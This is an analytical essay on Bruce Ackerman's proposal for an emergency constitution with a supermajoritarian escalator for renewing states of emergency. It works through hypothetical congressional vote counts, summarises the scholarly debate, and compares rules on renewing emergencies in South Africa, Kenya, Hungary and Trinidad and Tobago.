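# Bruce Ackerman's emergency constitution and the supermajoritarian escalator

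## States of emergency and the problem Ackerman wanted to solve

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed that a democracy should be able to declare a state of emergency after a major terrorist attack, and that the emergency should lapse within weeks or months unless the legislature votes to renew it. Each renewal would need a larger share of the votes, starting with a simple majority and rising to 60, 70 and then 80 percent. He called this rule the supermajoritarian escalator. It was part of what he called an emergency constitution, a set of rules for declaring, overseeing, limiting and ending emergencies.

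Ackerman wrote *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) two and a half years after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He feared a cycle in which politicians respond to an attack by passing repressive laws and promising security, a different group strikes a few years later, and the public demands harsher laws. He thought four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 would be enough to devastate civil liberties by 2050. He respected people who would defend every right at all times, but he expected them to lose, because a government that looks paralysed after an attack loses public support and ambitious politicians will then win applause by brushing rights aside. He was therefore willing to allow harsh measures for a short time to prevent permanent ones.

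### Emergency powers and how they become permanent

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which the government temporarily holds powers it normally lacks. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls, the ordinary chief executives, to appoint a dictator for six months, with no renewal. About ninety dictators served over three centuries and, by Ackerman's account, none broke the time limit. Modern constitutions differ considerably in how much emergency power they grant. Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution let the president suspend fundamental rights, including freedom of expression and the inviolability of the person. Ackerman attributes the caution of the present German constitution to the part those powers played in the Nazis' rise. Even in an emergency, it allows the government to hold a person without a judicial hearing for no more than four days.

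Detention is the most important power in Ackerman's argument. The ordinary protection against it is habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. Tushnet (2003) even says in *Defending Korematsu?* that guaranteeing this remedy is equivalent to guaranteeing the underlying rights. The United States Constitution allows the suspension of habeas corpus only "in Cases of Rebellion or Invasion" when public safety requires it, and contains little else about emergencies. Ackerman wants to permit preventive detention for a limited time, so that the government can hold people on suspicion without the evidence that criminal law requires.

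Temporary emergency powers tend to become a permanent part of ordinary government, a process called normalization that Gross (2003) describes in detail in *Chaos and Rules*. One of his cases begins in August 1988, when a bomb in Northern Ireland killed eight British soldiers. The government responded with measures that included limits on a suspect's right to silence. Ministers defended the limits as a way to deal with terrorists who had learned to say nothing to the police, but the order that followed was ordinary criminal legislation and covered every suspect in Northern Ireland. Six years later Parliament copied its provisions almost word for word into an act that applied beyond Northern Ireland. Opposition was stronger this time, but many of the opponents had accepted the same rules in 1988, and the public had had six years to get used to them.

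The other half of Gross's account concerns Israel. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations, aimed mainly at the Jewish community there, which denounced them as the makings of a police state. Israel kept the regulations after independence. Menachem Begin, as opposition leader in 1951, called the law tyrannical and immoral, but his own government later said that a country under siege could not give up special measures. Israeli governments also had a separate power to issue emergency regulations. They used it sparingly and mainly for security until the 1973 war, but after 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary policy.

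In these cases, each crisis starts from the powers officials held in the last one, so the powers grow over time. Officials also find the powers convenient and apply them to new problems. Courts uphold a measure in an emergency, and later judges cite the ruling in ordinary cases. Gross also observes that legislatures often extend emergency laws past their expiry dates, so a time limit alone is weak protection.

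### Neither war nor crime

When Ackerman wrote, American politicians were arguing about whether to treat terrorism as war or as crime. He thought neither the law of war nor criminal law suited terrorism.

Applying the law of war to terrorism would expose everyone to indefinite detention. In law, war is a conflict between sovereign states, with an identifiable enemy and an end marked by a public surrender or treaty. President Roosevelt could treat a captured American who had served in the German army as an "enemy combatant", outside the protection of the civilian courts, because very few people belonged to that army. But anyone can be suspected of helping al Qaeda, and President Bush had already put José Padilla, an American citizen, in a Navy brig as an enemy combatant. Because terrorist networks split, merge and recruit new members, no event will mark the end of the fighting.

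In *This Is Not a War*, a reply to his critics, Ackerman (2004) also worried that once the public accepts that the country is in a general war on terrorism, a president can present the invasion of another state as one more battle in it, and battles do not need the consent of Congress. He hoped that a president with a third option, a limited state of emergency, would have less reason to use the language of war.

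The case for sticking to criminal law is stronger, and Ackerman gives it more room. The Mafia may kill more people than terrorists do, yet nobody suspends the rights of the accused to fight it. During the Cold War, American presidents had evidence linking domestic Communist cells to the military intelligence of the Soviet Union, a nuclear power, but none declared those Communists enemy combatants. On this argument, small terrorist bands without a superpower's backing don't justify stronger measures.

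Ackerman argues that a terrorist bomb publicly challenges the government's claim to be in charge, whereas gangsters are mostly content to leave the elected mayor in office. The Cold War was dangerous, but it never produced an event at home that showed ordinary people their government failing to protect them, as the fall of the Twin Towers did. In his view, criminal law operates while the public is confident that the state can do its basic job, and a successful attack removes that confidence. This is more a claim about public behavior than about law, and his evidence for it is mostly the American reaction to September 11.

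### Reassurance and survival

This diagnosis leads Ackerman to a new justification for emergency powers, the reassurance rationale, under which government needs them after an attack to show a frightened public that the state is acting effectively. He contrasts it with the traditional existential rationale, under which the state needs them because it may be destroyed or overthrown.

Article 16 of the French constitution is Ackerman's example of the existential kind. As it stood when he wrote, the president could invoke it when a serious and immediate threat to the nation's institutions, independence, territory or international commitments had interrupted the normal working of public authority. The president alone decided whether those conditions held. He could then take whatever measures the circumstances required, with none excluded, for as long as he judged necessary. Charles de Gaulle is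 the only president Ackerman records as using it, in 1961, against an attempted military uprising in Algeria. Ackerman thinks the decision was probably right, but de Gaulle drew much criticism for keeping the powers for months after the uprising had collapsed.

The argument for such an open-ended grant is that the people who draft a constitution cannot know what the fatal threat will look like, so any limit they write may rule out the one measure that would have saved the state. If the state falls, it can no longer protect civil liberties in the long term. Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus on similar grounds, asking whether the government should go to pieces to keep one law unbroken.

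Ackerman's case for dropping this logic depends on separating the physical threat to the population from the political threat to the regime. He allowed that a future attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions, but it would not put al Qaeda in power. The surviving officials would fill the vacant posts and run the emergency services. Because the state will survive, it will have to live with whatever it did in its panic, and the main danger is a government that is "too strong in the long run". On that view, Article 16 is the wrong model for a mature democracy facing terrorism.

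The word "reassurance" drew criticism. David Cole, a civil liberties scholar, read the proposal as a plan to lock people up on thin suspicion so that a panicked public would feel better, and called that immoral. Ackerman replied that Cole had missed half the definition, since the emergency also had to help prevent a second strike. He reasoned that the attack has taken the security services by surprise, and they need time to work out who on their watch lists is involved. In his view, competent terrorists plan several strikes before the first, because planting people and materials becomes harder once the country is on alert. A second successful strike would kill many people and spread far more panic than the first. A brief sweep may therefore catch a few of the people involved, along with many who are not.

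Ackerman compared detaining terrorism suspects to quarantining the neighbours of a laboratory after a virus escapes. In his example, nobody can detect infection for sixty days, and each neighbour has only a small chance of carrying the virus. Anyone who would quarantine them, with decent treatment and financial help, accepts that the state may sometimes confine people who are probably harmless. He admitted that abuse of the suspects is far more likely, because people would hate them but sympathise with the neighbours.

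The comparison holds only if detention lowers the risk, and Ackerman has little evidence that it does. He can point to Ramzi Yousef, who planned to blow up eleven airliners after bombing the World Trade Center in 1993. But many officials expected a second strike after September 11, and it did not come. Ackerman concedes that an outsider cannot tell whether their prediction was sound. Cole cites past American dragnets, including the Palmer Raids on suspected radicals and the wartime internment of Japanese Americans, which he thinks show that the method is futile. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, accept the danger of a second strike only for the first hours, and see no reason to think one more likely in the following months than at any other time.

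### Leaving emergencies to the judges

The United States had managed without an emergency constitution, and many lawyers saw no need for one. In their model, courts handle emergencies case by case, deferring to the government during the crisis and later admitting that they deferred too much.

*Korematsu v. United States* is the standard case. In 1942 the government removed Fred Korematsu and 120,000 other people of Japanese ancestry (Salon, 2004) from their homes and interned them. The Supreme Court upheld the policy in 1944, in an opinion by Hugo Black, one of the great civil libertarians in its history. President Ford symbolically rescinded Roosevelt's order in 1976 and Congress voted compensation in 1988, but the Court had still not formally overruled the decision when Ackerman wrote. In *Civil Liberties in Wartime*, Stone (2003) argues that American crises from 1798 to Vietnam followed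 the same pattern of harshness and later regret.

Defenders of the model can argue that officials hesitate before they act because the law on emergencies is vague and judges speak of it with suspicion, and that written emergency procedures would remove this hesitation and tempt officials to declare emergencies over moderate crises. Tushnet adds that countries learn. Regret after each war makes some abuses harder to repeat, so violations get smaller from one war to the next. But he notes that after September 11 the harshest measures fell mostly on non-citizens, and that Americans may have learned to protect themselves partly by shifting the burden onto outsiders.

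Some evidence also counts against the idea that courts always give way to the government in emergencies. Tushnet discusses an early version of a study by Lee Epstein, Jeffrey Segal and Gary King of Supreme Court decisions between 1941 and 1999. In cases that made the front page of *The New York Times*, the person claiming a violation of rights won 60.4 percent of the time in wartime and 56.3 percent in peacetime. Tushnet doubts that this settles much, and he seems right. The count gives *Korematsu* the same weight as any other case, and it treats *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 contraception decision, as a wartime victory for liberty, though the case had nothing to do with war.

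Ackerman objects that judges may take too long to correct their emergency rulings. Taking decades to repudiate them is workable if a serious emergency comes once or twice in a lifetime. Regret over the rulings from the war with Japan could begin because that war ended. If attacks recur every few years, the next one comes while the justices are still considering the last, and permissive rulings accumulate with no calm period in which to repudiate them.

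### Acting openly outside the law

Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet also fear that emergency powers will become normal, but they suggest that in a grave enough emergency, officials should break the law, admit it, and leave the public to judge them.

Gross works through the example of a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and will not reveal where. He assumes that the police will torture her whatever the law says. He would still keep the ban absolute, because any legal exception would spread, and have officials who break it act openly and at their own risk. The people then decide whether to ratify what was done, through an act of indemnity or by re-electing the leader responsible, or to punish it through prosecution, civil suits or impeachment. His best argument is that officials who cannot be sure of forgiveness will break the ban only when the stakes are very high, and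 that judges no longer need to weaken a right for fear of leaving the state helpless.

Tushnet's strongest reason for keeping emergency acts outside the constitution comes from Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu*, which warned that a court ruling in favour of an emergency order leaves a principle lying about "like a loaded weapon" for any later official with a plausible claim of need. If the act stays outside the constitution, everyone can see that it was extraordinary, and those responsible can regret it and make reparation. Tushnet also doubts that emergency clauses restrain anyone. Their drafters cannot foresee the next crisis, so officials and judges will stretch the words to fit it. It is unclear, for example, whether the attack on the World Trade Center was an "invasion", or whether the threat of another attack is one. He concedes in a footnote that his own approach provides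 no restraint within the law.

Ackerman objects to this lack of restraint because an attack causes mass panic, and officials who have made a virtue of lawlessness have every reason to feed the panic and make their rule permanent. He adds that such a gamble makes sense only for a society fighting for its life, which Western democracies were not. This second objection is only partly convincing, since a bomb in a shopping mall does not threaten the state either. Ackerman's account of war raises a more serious difficulty for Gross. Ratification depends on a calm period after the crisis, and a struggle against terrorism may never provide one.

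Tushnet's doubt that wording can withstand being stretched remains a problem for any emergency constitution, and it helps explain why Ackerman relies so heavily on votes. Lawyers can argue for years over the meaning of "invasion", but they would find it much harder to dispute whether a vote reached 60 percent of a legislature.

### Attacks that are rare, but not too rare

Ackerman claimed that his design suited only what he called episodic terrorism in established democracies, where attacks on the scale of September 11 remain exceptional but come too often for courts to repair the damage by slowly correcting their mistakes. He expected it to fail if attacks became too frequent, in which case, he wrote, "no legal structure will save us from a civil liberties disaster." His example was a Palestinian uprising that continued for years at the intensity of the early 2000s. Israel, he noted, had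 been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and a simple majority of parliament could renew it any number of times.

A hostile Commonweal review of Ackerman's later book also suggested that he had underestimated the existential threat in a struggle that never ends. His argument depends on the state surviving the danger and on the danger subsiding between attacks. He thought both were likely for the West, and for America in particular, "for a very long time to come", but warned that such predictions are unreliable.

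## How the escalator works, vote by vote

Ackerman's case for the escalator depends on how politicians would behave as each renewal vote approached.

### The timetable

An emergency starts when the president or prime minister declares one after an actual attack. Ackerman lets the executive use emergency powers without a legislative vote for one week if the legislature is sitting, and for no more than two weeks if it is not. The powers then lapse unless a simple majority of the legislature has approved them.

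In the 2004 article, that approval lasts two or three months. A 60 percent vote then extends the emergency for two months, a 70 percent vote extends it for another two, and each two-month extension after that requires 80 percent. In principle, an emergency could last for years if four-fifths of the legislature kept voting to renew it every two months.

Later versions of the proposal change little. In the Center for American Progress' excerpt from *Before the Next Attack*, Ackerman's 2006 book, the first approval lasts "only two months" and requires a majority of both houses of Congress, whereas the article mentions only the legislature. His piece for *The American Prospect* gives the same terms in almost the same words. The main text of the book seems to have kept the article's looser wording, because Commonweal's reviewer reports a first extension of two or three months. Ackerman told *Prospect*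 readers that he had no stake in the details, and in the book he says he gives exact numbers so that others have something concrete to criticize.

A review of the book in the Catholic magazine America is unreliable on the timetable. It describes 30-day extensions and thresholds that rise, presumably, to 100 percent, but neither appears in Ackerman's article or the book's introduction. The higher threshold would matter a great deal, because a single legislator could end an emergency at 100 percent, while it takes about a fifth of one house at 80 percent.

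Ackerman changed the rules for detention between the article and the book. The article lets the government hold people for 45 or 60 days without even reasonable suspicion. The book requires reasonable suspicion and sets the limit at 45 days. David Cole, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, says that Ackerman added the requirement in response to Cole's earlier criticism. Cole thinks the requirement has no effect, because no judge may test the suspicion while the person is in jail, and compensation afterwards does not depend on it.

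### Counting the votes

Suppose the scheme had been law on September 11, 2001, and President Bush had declared an emergency that day. Congress was in session, so the first vote would have been due about September 18. The figures below assume that Congress voted on the last permitted day each time, that the first approval lasted two months, that every seat was filled, and that every member voted. The blocking minority is the smallest number of legislators whose votes against renewal end the emergency.

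| Vote due | Share needed | Senate votes to renew | Senate votes to block | House votes to renew | House votes to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 18, 2001 | Simple majority | 51 | 50 | 218 | 218 |
| November 18, 2001 | 60 percent | 60 | 41 | 261 | 175 |
| January 18, 2002 | 70 percent | 70 | 31 | 305 | 131 |
| March 18, 2002, and every two months after | 80 percent | 80 | 21 | 348 | 88 |

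At the first vote, opponents need half the Senate or a majority of the House, though the vice president could break a 50–50 Senate tie in the government's favor. By March, they need 21 senators, who could come from as few as eleven states, or 88 representatives. Because both houses must approve, opponents only have to win in one. The emergency would end even if all 435 representatives and 79 senators wanted it to continue.

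As the thresholds rise, a president also needs more help from the other party. If his party holds 55 Senate seats and all 55 senators vote with him, he needs no opposition votes in September, 5 in November, 15 in January and 25 in March.

Ackerman's article leaves open whether the 80 percent threshold applies to all members or only to those who vote. South Africa's two-step rule, the closest real precedent, counts all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If only votes cast count and 90 senators vote, it takes 19 to block renewal at the 80 percent threshold. An attack might also kill or strand too many members for a quorum. Ackerman wants the constitution to provide a substitute for that case, and he points to Germany, where a joint committee of the two chambers can act in their place.

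Ackerman accepts that some readers will find the timetable too fast, and he is open to slowing it down by using three-month periods, raising the threshold more gradually or stopping below 80 percent. With three-month periods throughout, the first 80 percent vote in this example moves from March to June 2002.

Ackerman tried a similar thought experiment. He reasoned that for the emergency to last two years after September 11, Congress would have had to renew it repeatedly by 80 percent majorities, which he thought virtually impossible without a second serious strike. On the dates above, keeping the emergency alive until September 2003 would have taken nine consecutive 80 percent votes in each house. He concluded that José Padilla, whom the government might well have detained during the emergency, would have been freed with compensation long before then unless the government had charged him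 with a crime.

Padilla's case does not fit the calendar very well. Federal agents arrested him in May 2002, two months after the first 80 percent vote would have taken place. If that vote had failed, the government would have had no emergency power to detain him. It would have had to charge him, release him, or claim wartime powers, as it in fact did. Ackerman answers that the Supreme Court would then have seen the claim as an attempt to evade a careful statute. That may be right, but Padilla's freedom would still have depended on the judges.

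### Why vote again, and why raise the bar

Ackerman's simplest argument is that if the powers expire every two months, politicians and the press have to ask each time whether the powers are still necessary, and nobody can easily mistake the emergency for ordinary government. This seems right as far as it goes, but much of the benefit comes from the powers lapsing when the legislature does nothing. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, each house of Congress is supposed to meet every six months to consider ending an emergency. Ackerman reports that by 2004 neither house had ever done so, and the emergencies continued. Under his rule, a Congress that wanted to keep the powers would have to vote to extend them.

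Repeated votes can also become routine, as Israel's renewals by simple majority suggest. Ackerman concedes this, and he wants the threshold to rise in large part because he worries that successive approvals will wear away the sense that emergency powers are for truly extraordinary crises.

Ackerman also argues on principle for raising the required majority. He holds that detaining someone without proper evidence becomes a greater wrong with time, since six months or a year in preventive detention disrupts a life far more than a week or a month does. But under his own rules nobody could spend six months in preventive detention, because the prosecutor must produce hard evidence after 45 or 60 days and the police may not release a detainee and immediately seize him again. The time limit on each detention protects the individual, while the escalator limits how long the state can go on detaining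 new people. That second limit is still worth having, but his point about long imprisonment supports it less than he suggests.

### Would a fifth of the legislature vote no?

The escalator depends mainly on Ackerman's prediction that modern societies are too divided for four-fifths of a legislature to agree for long, unless terrorists succeed in striking repeatedly. He therefore expects that once the threshold reaches 80 percent, everyone will see that the emergency will soon end.

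Ackerman's evidence for the United States comes from a scorecard by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), an advocacy group, on the 107th Congress, which was sitting on September 11. The ACLU graded representatives on fifteen civil liberties issues. Of these representatives, 198 voted its way on half of the issues, 176 on 60 percent, 150 on 70 percent and 115 on 80 percent. In the Senate, 44 members sided with it on at least three issues out of five.

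The totals seem to support Ackerman at the upper thresholds. The 115 most reliable representatives alone outnumber the 88 needed to block an 80 percent renewal, and the 150 at the next level outnumber the 131 needed to block at 70 percent. The margin is thin at 60 percent, where blocking takes 175 representatives and the ACLU found 176 who agreed with it on three issues in five. Any of them could still have voted for renewal.

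An ACLU score averages over many questions that the ACLU chose, while renewing an emergency is a single question that members would face while people were still frightened. The same Congress, as Ackerman says, passed the USA PATRIOT Act by overwhelming margins just after the attacks, so many of the legislators with good scores must have voted for it. The scorecard is decent evidence that enough potential dissenters existed, but little evidence of how many would have dissented in November 2001 or March 2002.

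Martha Minow, a Harvard law professor, doubts that they would have emerged with time. In *The Constitution as Black Box During National Emergencies* (2006), she notes that when Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act almost five years after September 11, it made all but two of the provisions permanent and widened the government's power of secret surveillance. Cole adds that Congress did nothing for Padilla or for Yaser Hamdi, another citizen in military detention, during the years they were held, although lawyers and the public widely condemned their treatment.

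These examples seriously weaken the idea that legislatures calm down on schedule. They count less against the escalator, because 21 senators can eventually block an extension even if the majority never calms down. When a law can pass by simple majority, its opponents know they will lose, and some will not take the political risk of voting against it. They might take that risk if they could win. However, a majority blocked by 21 senators could try to repeal the escalator, which in the United States would be an ordinary statute.

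The prediction also has to change outside the United States. European members of parliament mostly vote as their party leaders decide, so individual consciences matter less. Ackerman expects the larger number of parties under proportional representation to make up for this, with the leaders of the smaller parties making the crucial decisions. A disciplined parliament with one dominant party would have neither safeguard, and a party with two-thirds of the seats would win the 60 percent vote without other parties' support.

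### Elections

A state of emergency helps the party in power at election time, because it can tell voters that patriots do not change leaders in a crisis. Ackerman replies that the escalator gives smaller and smaller minorities a veto over this tactic. Even if the opposition lets the emergency continue through a campaign, the governing party cannot easily present itself as the country's only savior, because its emergency powers depend on opposition votes.

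The timing considerably weakens this argument. The governing party needs no other party's votes for the first nine or ten weeks. If the attack had come on September 11 of an election year, approval by a simple majority would have lasted until November 18, after Americans vote. The governing party could have campaigned until election day under an emergency it alone had approved. Prime ministers in many countries can also choose the date of an election, although when Ackerman wrote, some constitutions, including those of France, Hungary and Romania, forbade dissolving parliament during an emergency.

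It is also unclear how freely an opposition would use its veto with an election coming. In the book's introduction, reprinted by the Center for American Progress, Ackerman predicts that competitive elections will tempt politicians to call their rivals soft on terrorism. A party that had just voted to end the emergency would be an obvious target. The opposition might vote to extend the emergency to avoid the blame, in which case the parties would share responsibility but the emergency would continue.

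Ackerman would deny the emergency authorities any power of censorship, partly because a censored opposition would have a reason to end the emergency early just to speak freely again. If its members can already speak freely, they can vote on whether the emergency powers are necessary.

### Milder government

Ackerman expects the later votes to influence the executive from the start. A president who knows he will need 60 percent and then 70 percent has reason to use his powers cautiously, because the public will object if his officials act without restraint.

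The same deadline could encourage haste, because officials who expect to lose the power to detain people in a few months might use it as widely as they can. Ackerman's two answers both depend on making detentions costly.

When the emergency ends, all the remaining cases reach prosecutors at once, and they must release everyone against whom they lack solid evidence. To avoid that embarrassment, they should start investigating early, and when they find nothing, they become a lobby inside the government for releasing people. Innocent detainees also receive compensation, which Ackerman's book sets at $500 a day, and the money comes out of the security services' own budget.

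The payments look too small to restrain the government much. Compensation for a full 45 days of detention is $22,500 per person. According to Cole, the government arrested more than a thousand people in the seven weeks after September 11. Paying a thousand of them the full amount would cost $22.5 million, while Ackerman expects a government to spend billions in the months after an attack. He admits that agencies may count on Congress to cover some of the bill. Commonweal's reviewer had the opposite fear, that the payments would make investigators too timid to break up terrorist networks. Given the sums involved, both the hope and the fear seem overstated, though a small agency might feel the cost. The pressure on prosecutors seems more promising, since it depends on embarrassment and workload.

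Ackerman also hopes the votes will protect the groups that the public associates with each wave of terrorism, because legislators who answer to those groups become harder to ignore as the threshold rises. He expects this to work better in Europe, with its larger Muslim minorities, than in the United States during the wave that began in 2001. By his account, then, the check is weakest for small groups, which also have the fewest other defenses.

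### A decent excuse to vote no

Ackerman's most interesting argument is about cowardice, although he describes it more kindly. Just after an attack, a legislator who cares about civil liberties can vote for the emergency without doing harm, because it needs only a bare majority and would pass anyway, whether by 99 to 1 or 75 to 25. Having shown toughness on terrorism, the same legislator can say at the third or fourth vote that two renewals were enough, congratulate the president on getting the situation under control and call for a return to normal life. In Ackerman's example, that vote is 79 to 21 and the emergency ends.

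Ackerman thinks a constitutional definition of an emergency would help here, even if lawyers stretched it during the first panic. As the president comes back for larger and larger majorities, the gap between the definition and the facts becomes harder to explain, and undecided members have a respectable reason to vote no.

This is a plausible account of how politicians behave, and it explains why Ackerman is not worried about the lopsided votes that follow an attack. But it leaves out how the escalator makes dissent riskier. When a vote splits 75 to 25, the 25 would only be registering a protest under ordinary rules, but under an 80 percent rule they end the emergency, and everyone will know whom to blame if a bomb goes off the following week. Ackerman comes close to admitting this when he writes about the return to normal. He expects that many people will not have recovered from the last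 attack, that some politicians will warn of the next one, and that even committed civil libertarians will find it hard not to doubt whether it is safe to stop. Earlier votes for the emergency would help dissenters answer the charge that they are weak on terrorism, but would not help much if they were accused of having been wrong to end it.

Ackerman expects a failed vote to renew the emergency to help the courts as well. Judges tend to be very cautious after an attack, and he thinks they should be, but they need to know when to return to protecting rights in the ordinary way. The end of the emergency gives them that signal. Because the legislature has taken public responsibility for ending it, judges can act even if most legislators and most of the public are still afraid, and even though only 21 percent of the legislature brought it about.

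### Declaring a new emergency

In a footnote, Ackerman proposes that after an emergency expires, the majority needed to declare a new one falls on the same schedule by which it rose. Otherwise, a government could easily evade the escalator by letting one emergency lapse and declaring another the next morning by simple majority.

If the vote on March 18, 2002 had failed, a new emergency would have needed 80 percent approval until May 18, 70 percent until July 18, and 60 percent until September 18. After those six months, a simple majority would again have been enough.

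The two-sentence footnote leaves open whether the executive would still get its unilateral window while the threshold is high. If it would, a president could declare an emergency, use the powers for a week, lose the vote and try again. The rule also applies to genuine new attacks. Emergency powers after a second strike in April 2002 would have needed 80 percent approval just when the public was most frightened. Ackerman would probably not mind, since he assumes that near-unanimous votes follow a major attack and allows that repeated strikes would sustain even 80 percent majorities. But after a medium-sized attack that divided opinion, a fifth of either house could refuse powers that a simple majority would have granted a year earlier for the same event.

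### Letting the opposition see the files

All these votes depend on legislators knowing what the government has been doing, and Ackerman realized that the escalator makes this less likely. The security services' early sweeps are almost certain to catch many innocent people, and the executive will want to hide that.

If renewal took only a simple majority, a president could survive bad publicity by appealing to his own party's loyalty. Under the escalator that is not enough, because the president with 55 loyal senators needs 25 votes from the other side by the following March. Each story about a wrongly imprisoned shopkeeper could lose him the vote to renew the emergency. Ackerman concludes that hiding the embarrassing facts may look like the president's only hope.

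Ackerman would keep some information from the public because terrorists could use it. News of where the police are searching is useful to them for a few days, and other information stays sensitive for longer. He would share these secrets with opposition politicians, who have a motive to use them. Members of opposition parties would hold a majority of the seats on the committees that oversee the emergency, and one of them would take the chair. To keep out the most partisan candidates, the opposition would have to offer three names, and the legislative majority would pick the one it found least offensive.

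The executive would have to give these committees immediate access to all documents. The committee majority would decide what to tell the public. Ackerman thinks it would choose sensibly, because its members would not want to protect the government from embarrassment but would strongly want to avoid being accused of helping terrorists. Before each renewal, the committees would have to report to the other legislators, in secret session if necessary. Those legislators could repeat the main points in public when defending their votes. After the emergency ended, an inquest with an opposition chair and majority would examine how the government had run it and, within a year, publish a report with recommendations.

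In a country like the United States, Ackerman treats the party that does not hold the presidency as the opposition. He gives it the oversight role even if it has the majority in the legislature, because the president commands the security services and so controls what they reveal. He does not adapt the rule about the three names, which assumes that the opposition is in the minority. When the opposition has the majority, the president's party would presumably make the choice.

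Americans may find it strange for a majority to give up control of committees, but Ackerman notes that the practice is common elsewhere. In Germany in 2003 the chancellor's party chaired nine of the parliament's 21 committees, and opposition members chaired at least ten committees in Britain's House of Commons. Ackerman found much less precedent for the control of information during emergencies and could cite only the constitution of Ethiopia, whose democratic credentials he doubted. The Ethiopian constitution creates a board that must publish, within a month, the names of everyone arrested under an emergency and the reasons for their arrest.

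Minow thinks this part of the plan is detached from real politics. Journalists and leaks, not congressional oversight, revealed the Bush administration's secret prisons and domestic surveillance. She also doubts that a party controlling both Congress and the presidency would ever agree to such committees, and questions whether opposition members would be as vigilant as Ackerman imagines. Once the surveillance program became public, the Democrats resisted it weakly, and some Republicans, such as Senator Arlen Specter, scrutinized it at least as hard.

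The failures of oversight that Minow describes count partly against Ackerman's plan. The president's party controlled Congress for much of the period, which is the arrangement Ackerman wanted to replace. But Democrats chaired the Senate's committees from June 2001 to January 2003, when the surveillance program and the secret prisons began, and opposition control was not enough to expose them. Those committees did lack the complete access to documents that Ackerman would require. The Democrats' weak response to the surveillance program is harder to excuse, because the facts were already public. Opposition members who fear looking soft on terrorism may stay silent even when they have the files. Ackerman gives a contrary example, Harry Truman's Senate committee in the Second World War, which investigated vigorously although the president's own party ran it. He treats it as a lucky exception,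 and together with Specter's example it suggests that the character of individual legislators matters as well as their party.

Ackerman's plan also depends on the executive handing over the documents, and Minow sees no reason to assume that it will. Ackerman expects constant quarrels over secrecy and would leave most of them to the politicians, with the courts stepping in occasionally when the executive abuses its position. He admits that the executive has most of the advantages in these disputes. Legislators facing the 80 percent vote could refuse to renew until the documents arrived, a threat that gets stronger as the threshold rises but works only for documents they know exist.

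## Supermajority renewal in actual constitutions and actual votes

Very few constitutions make an emergency harder to renew than to start, and governments have seldom used the provisions that do. Trinidad and Tobago, which had three states of emergency between December 2024 and September 2026, comes closest to a practical test. For other countries, the best available test is to check how many of Ackerman's rising thresholds actual legislative votes would have met.

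### South Africa's two steps

In 2004 Ackerman knew of one existing escalator, in section 37 of South Africa's 1996 constitution, and he called it "a genuine breakthrough". The drafters had lived through the long state of emergency of the apartheid era. Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa* (1996) limits a declaration to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs at least 60 percent. Each extension can last up to three months, and each vote must follow a public debate. With 400 seats, the first extension needs 201 votes and each later one needs 240, however many members attend.

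Section 37 also relies on judges far more than Ackerman does. Any competent court may rule on whether a declaration or an extension is valid. A court must review each detention within ten days and release the detainee unless continued detention is necessary to restore peace and order. So even a well-documented South African emergency would be weak evidence of how an escalator works without strong courts.

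Ackerman worried that South Africa's thresholds stop rising at 60 percent, and he wanted more steps. He noted that the African National Congress (ANC) had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, 26 more than it needed to renew an emergency indefinitely on party-line votes. A 70 percent step would have required 280 votes, but it might not have constrained the ANC for long. The party won 279 seats in 2004, and defections from other parties soon took it past 280. It would still have needed other parties' votes to reach 80 percent.

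The African National Congress then fell to 230 seats in 2019 and 159 in 2024. The 60 percent rule, which would not have restrained the government in 2004, would now force any government to find partners. How much a fixed threshold restrains a government depends mostly on the last election, whose result drafters can't know in advance. South Africa has not tested the rule, since it declared no emergency under section 37 during the COVID-19 pandemic or the July 2021 riots, which killed more than 300 people.

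### Kenya and Hungary

Article 58 of Kenya's 2010 constitution is stricter than South Africa's constitution. A declaration of emergency lasts 14 days. The first extension needs the votes of two thirds of all members of the National Assembly, and any later one needs three quarters. No extension can exceed two months. In an assembly of 349 members, the thresholds are 233 votes and then 262.

Kenya's rule lacks the easy first vote that Ackerman wants just after an attack, so a government has to win over much of the opposition within two weeks. Kenyan governments have so far used other powers. In March 2020 the government imposed a night curfew under the Public Order Act, an ordinary statute, and in June 2024 it sent soldiers to deal with protests under a different article of the constitution. The high threshold may have encouraged this, though the other powers were also easier to use.

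In Hungary, the government has been able to meet the threshold alone. When Ackerman wrote, the constitution required a two-thirds vote before an emergency could take effect. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won two thirds of the seats in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. They used the first of those majorities to write a new constitution, which let the government declare a "state of danger" by itself. Decrees issued under a state of danger lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On March 30, 2020, parliament voted 137 to 53 to let the pandemic decrees continue with no end date. The state of danger ended that June. In May 2022 the government declared another, citing the war in Ukraine, and parliament was still renewing it in 2025. By then a constitutional amendment required a two-thirds vote of the members present for renewal, which the governing parties could supply on their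 own.

The 137 votes in 2020 came to 72 percent of the votes cast and 69 percent of all 199 members. That would have met a 60 percent threshold, but a 70 percent threshold only if absent members did not count. An 80 percent threshold would have stopped the bill, and there is a little direct evidence that such a threshold can stop a government. A week earlier, the government had asked parliament to skip the usual waiting period for the bill, which took a four-fifths vote, and the opposition refused. The refusal only delayed the bill by a week, because passing it did not require four fifths.

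### Trinidad and Tobago's six months

In Trinidad and Tobago, a proclamation of emergency lasts 15 days. The House of Representatives can extend it by a simple majority, for up to three months at a time and six months in total, as the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago's *Extension of state of public emergency for a further three months* (2025) sets out. The attorney general, John Jeremie, said that any extension beyond six months needs the votes of three fifths of the members of both the House and the Senate, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported in October 2025. The constitution dates from 1976, so if it has always included the three-fifths clause, South Africa's escalator was not the first.

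The higher threshold matters in the Senate, because the government already has 28 of the 41 elected seats in the House, well over three fifths. Nine of the 31 senators are independents chosen by the country's president, and in practice the government needs the votes of four of them.

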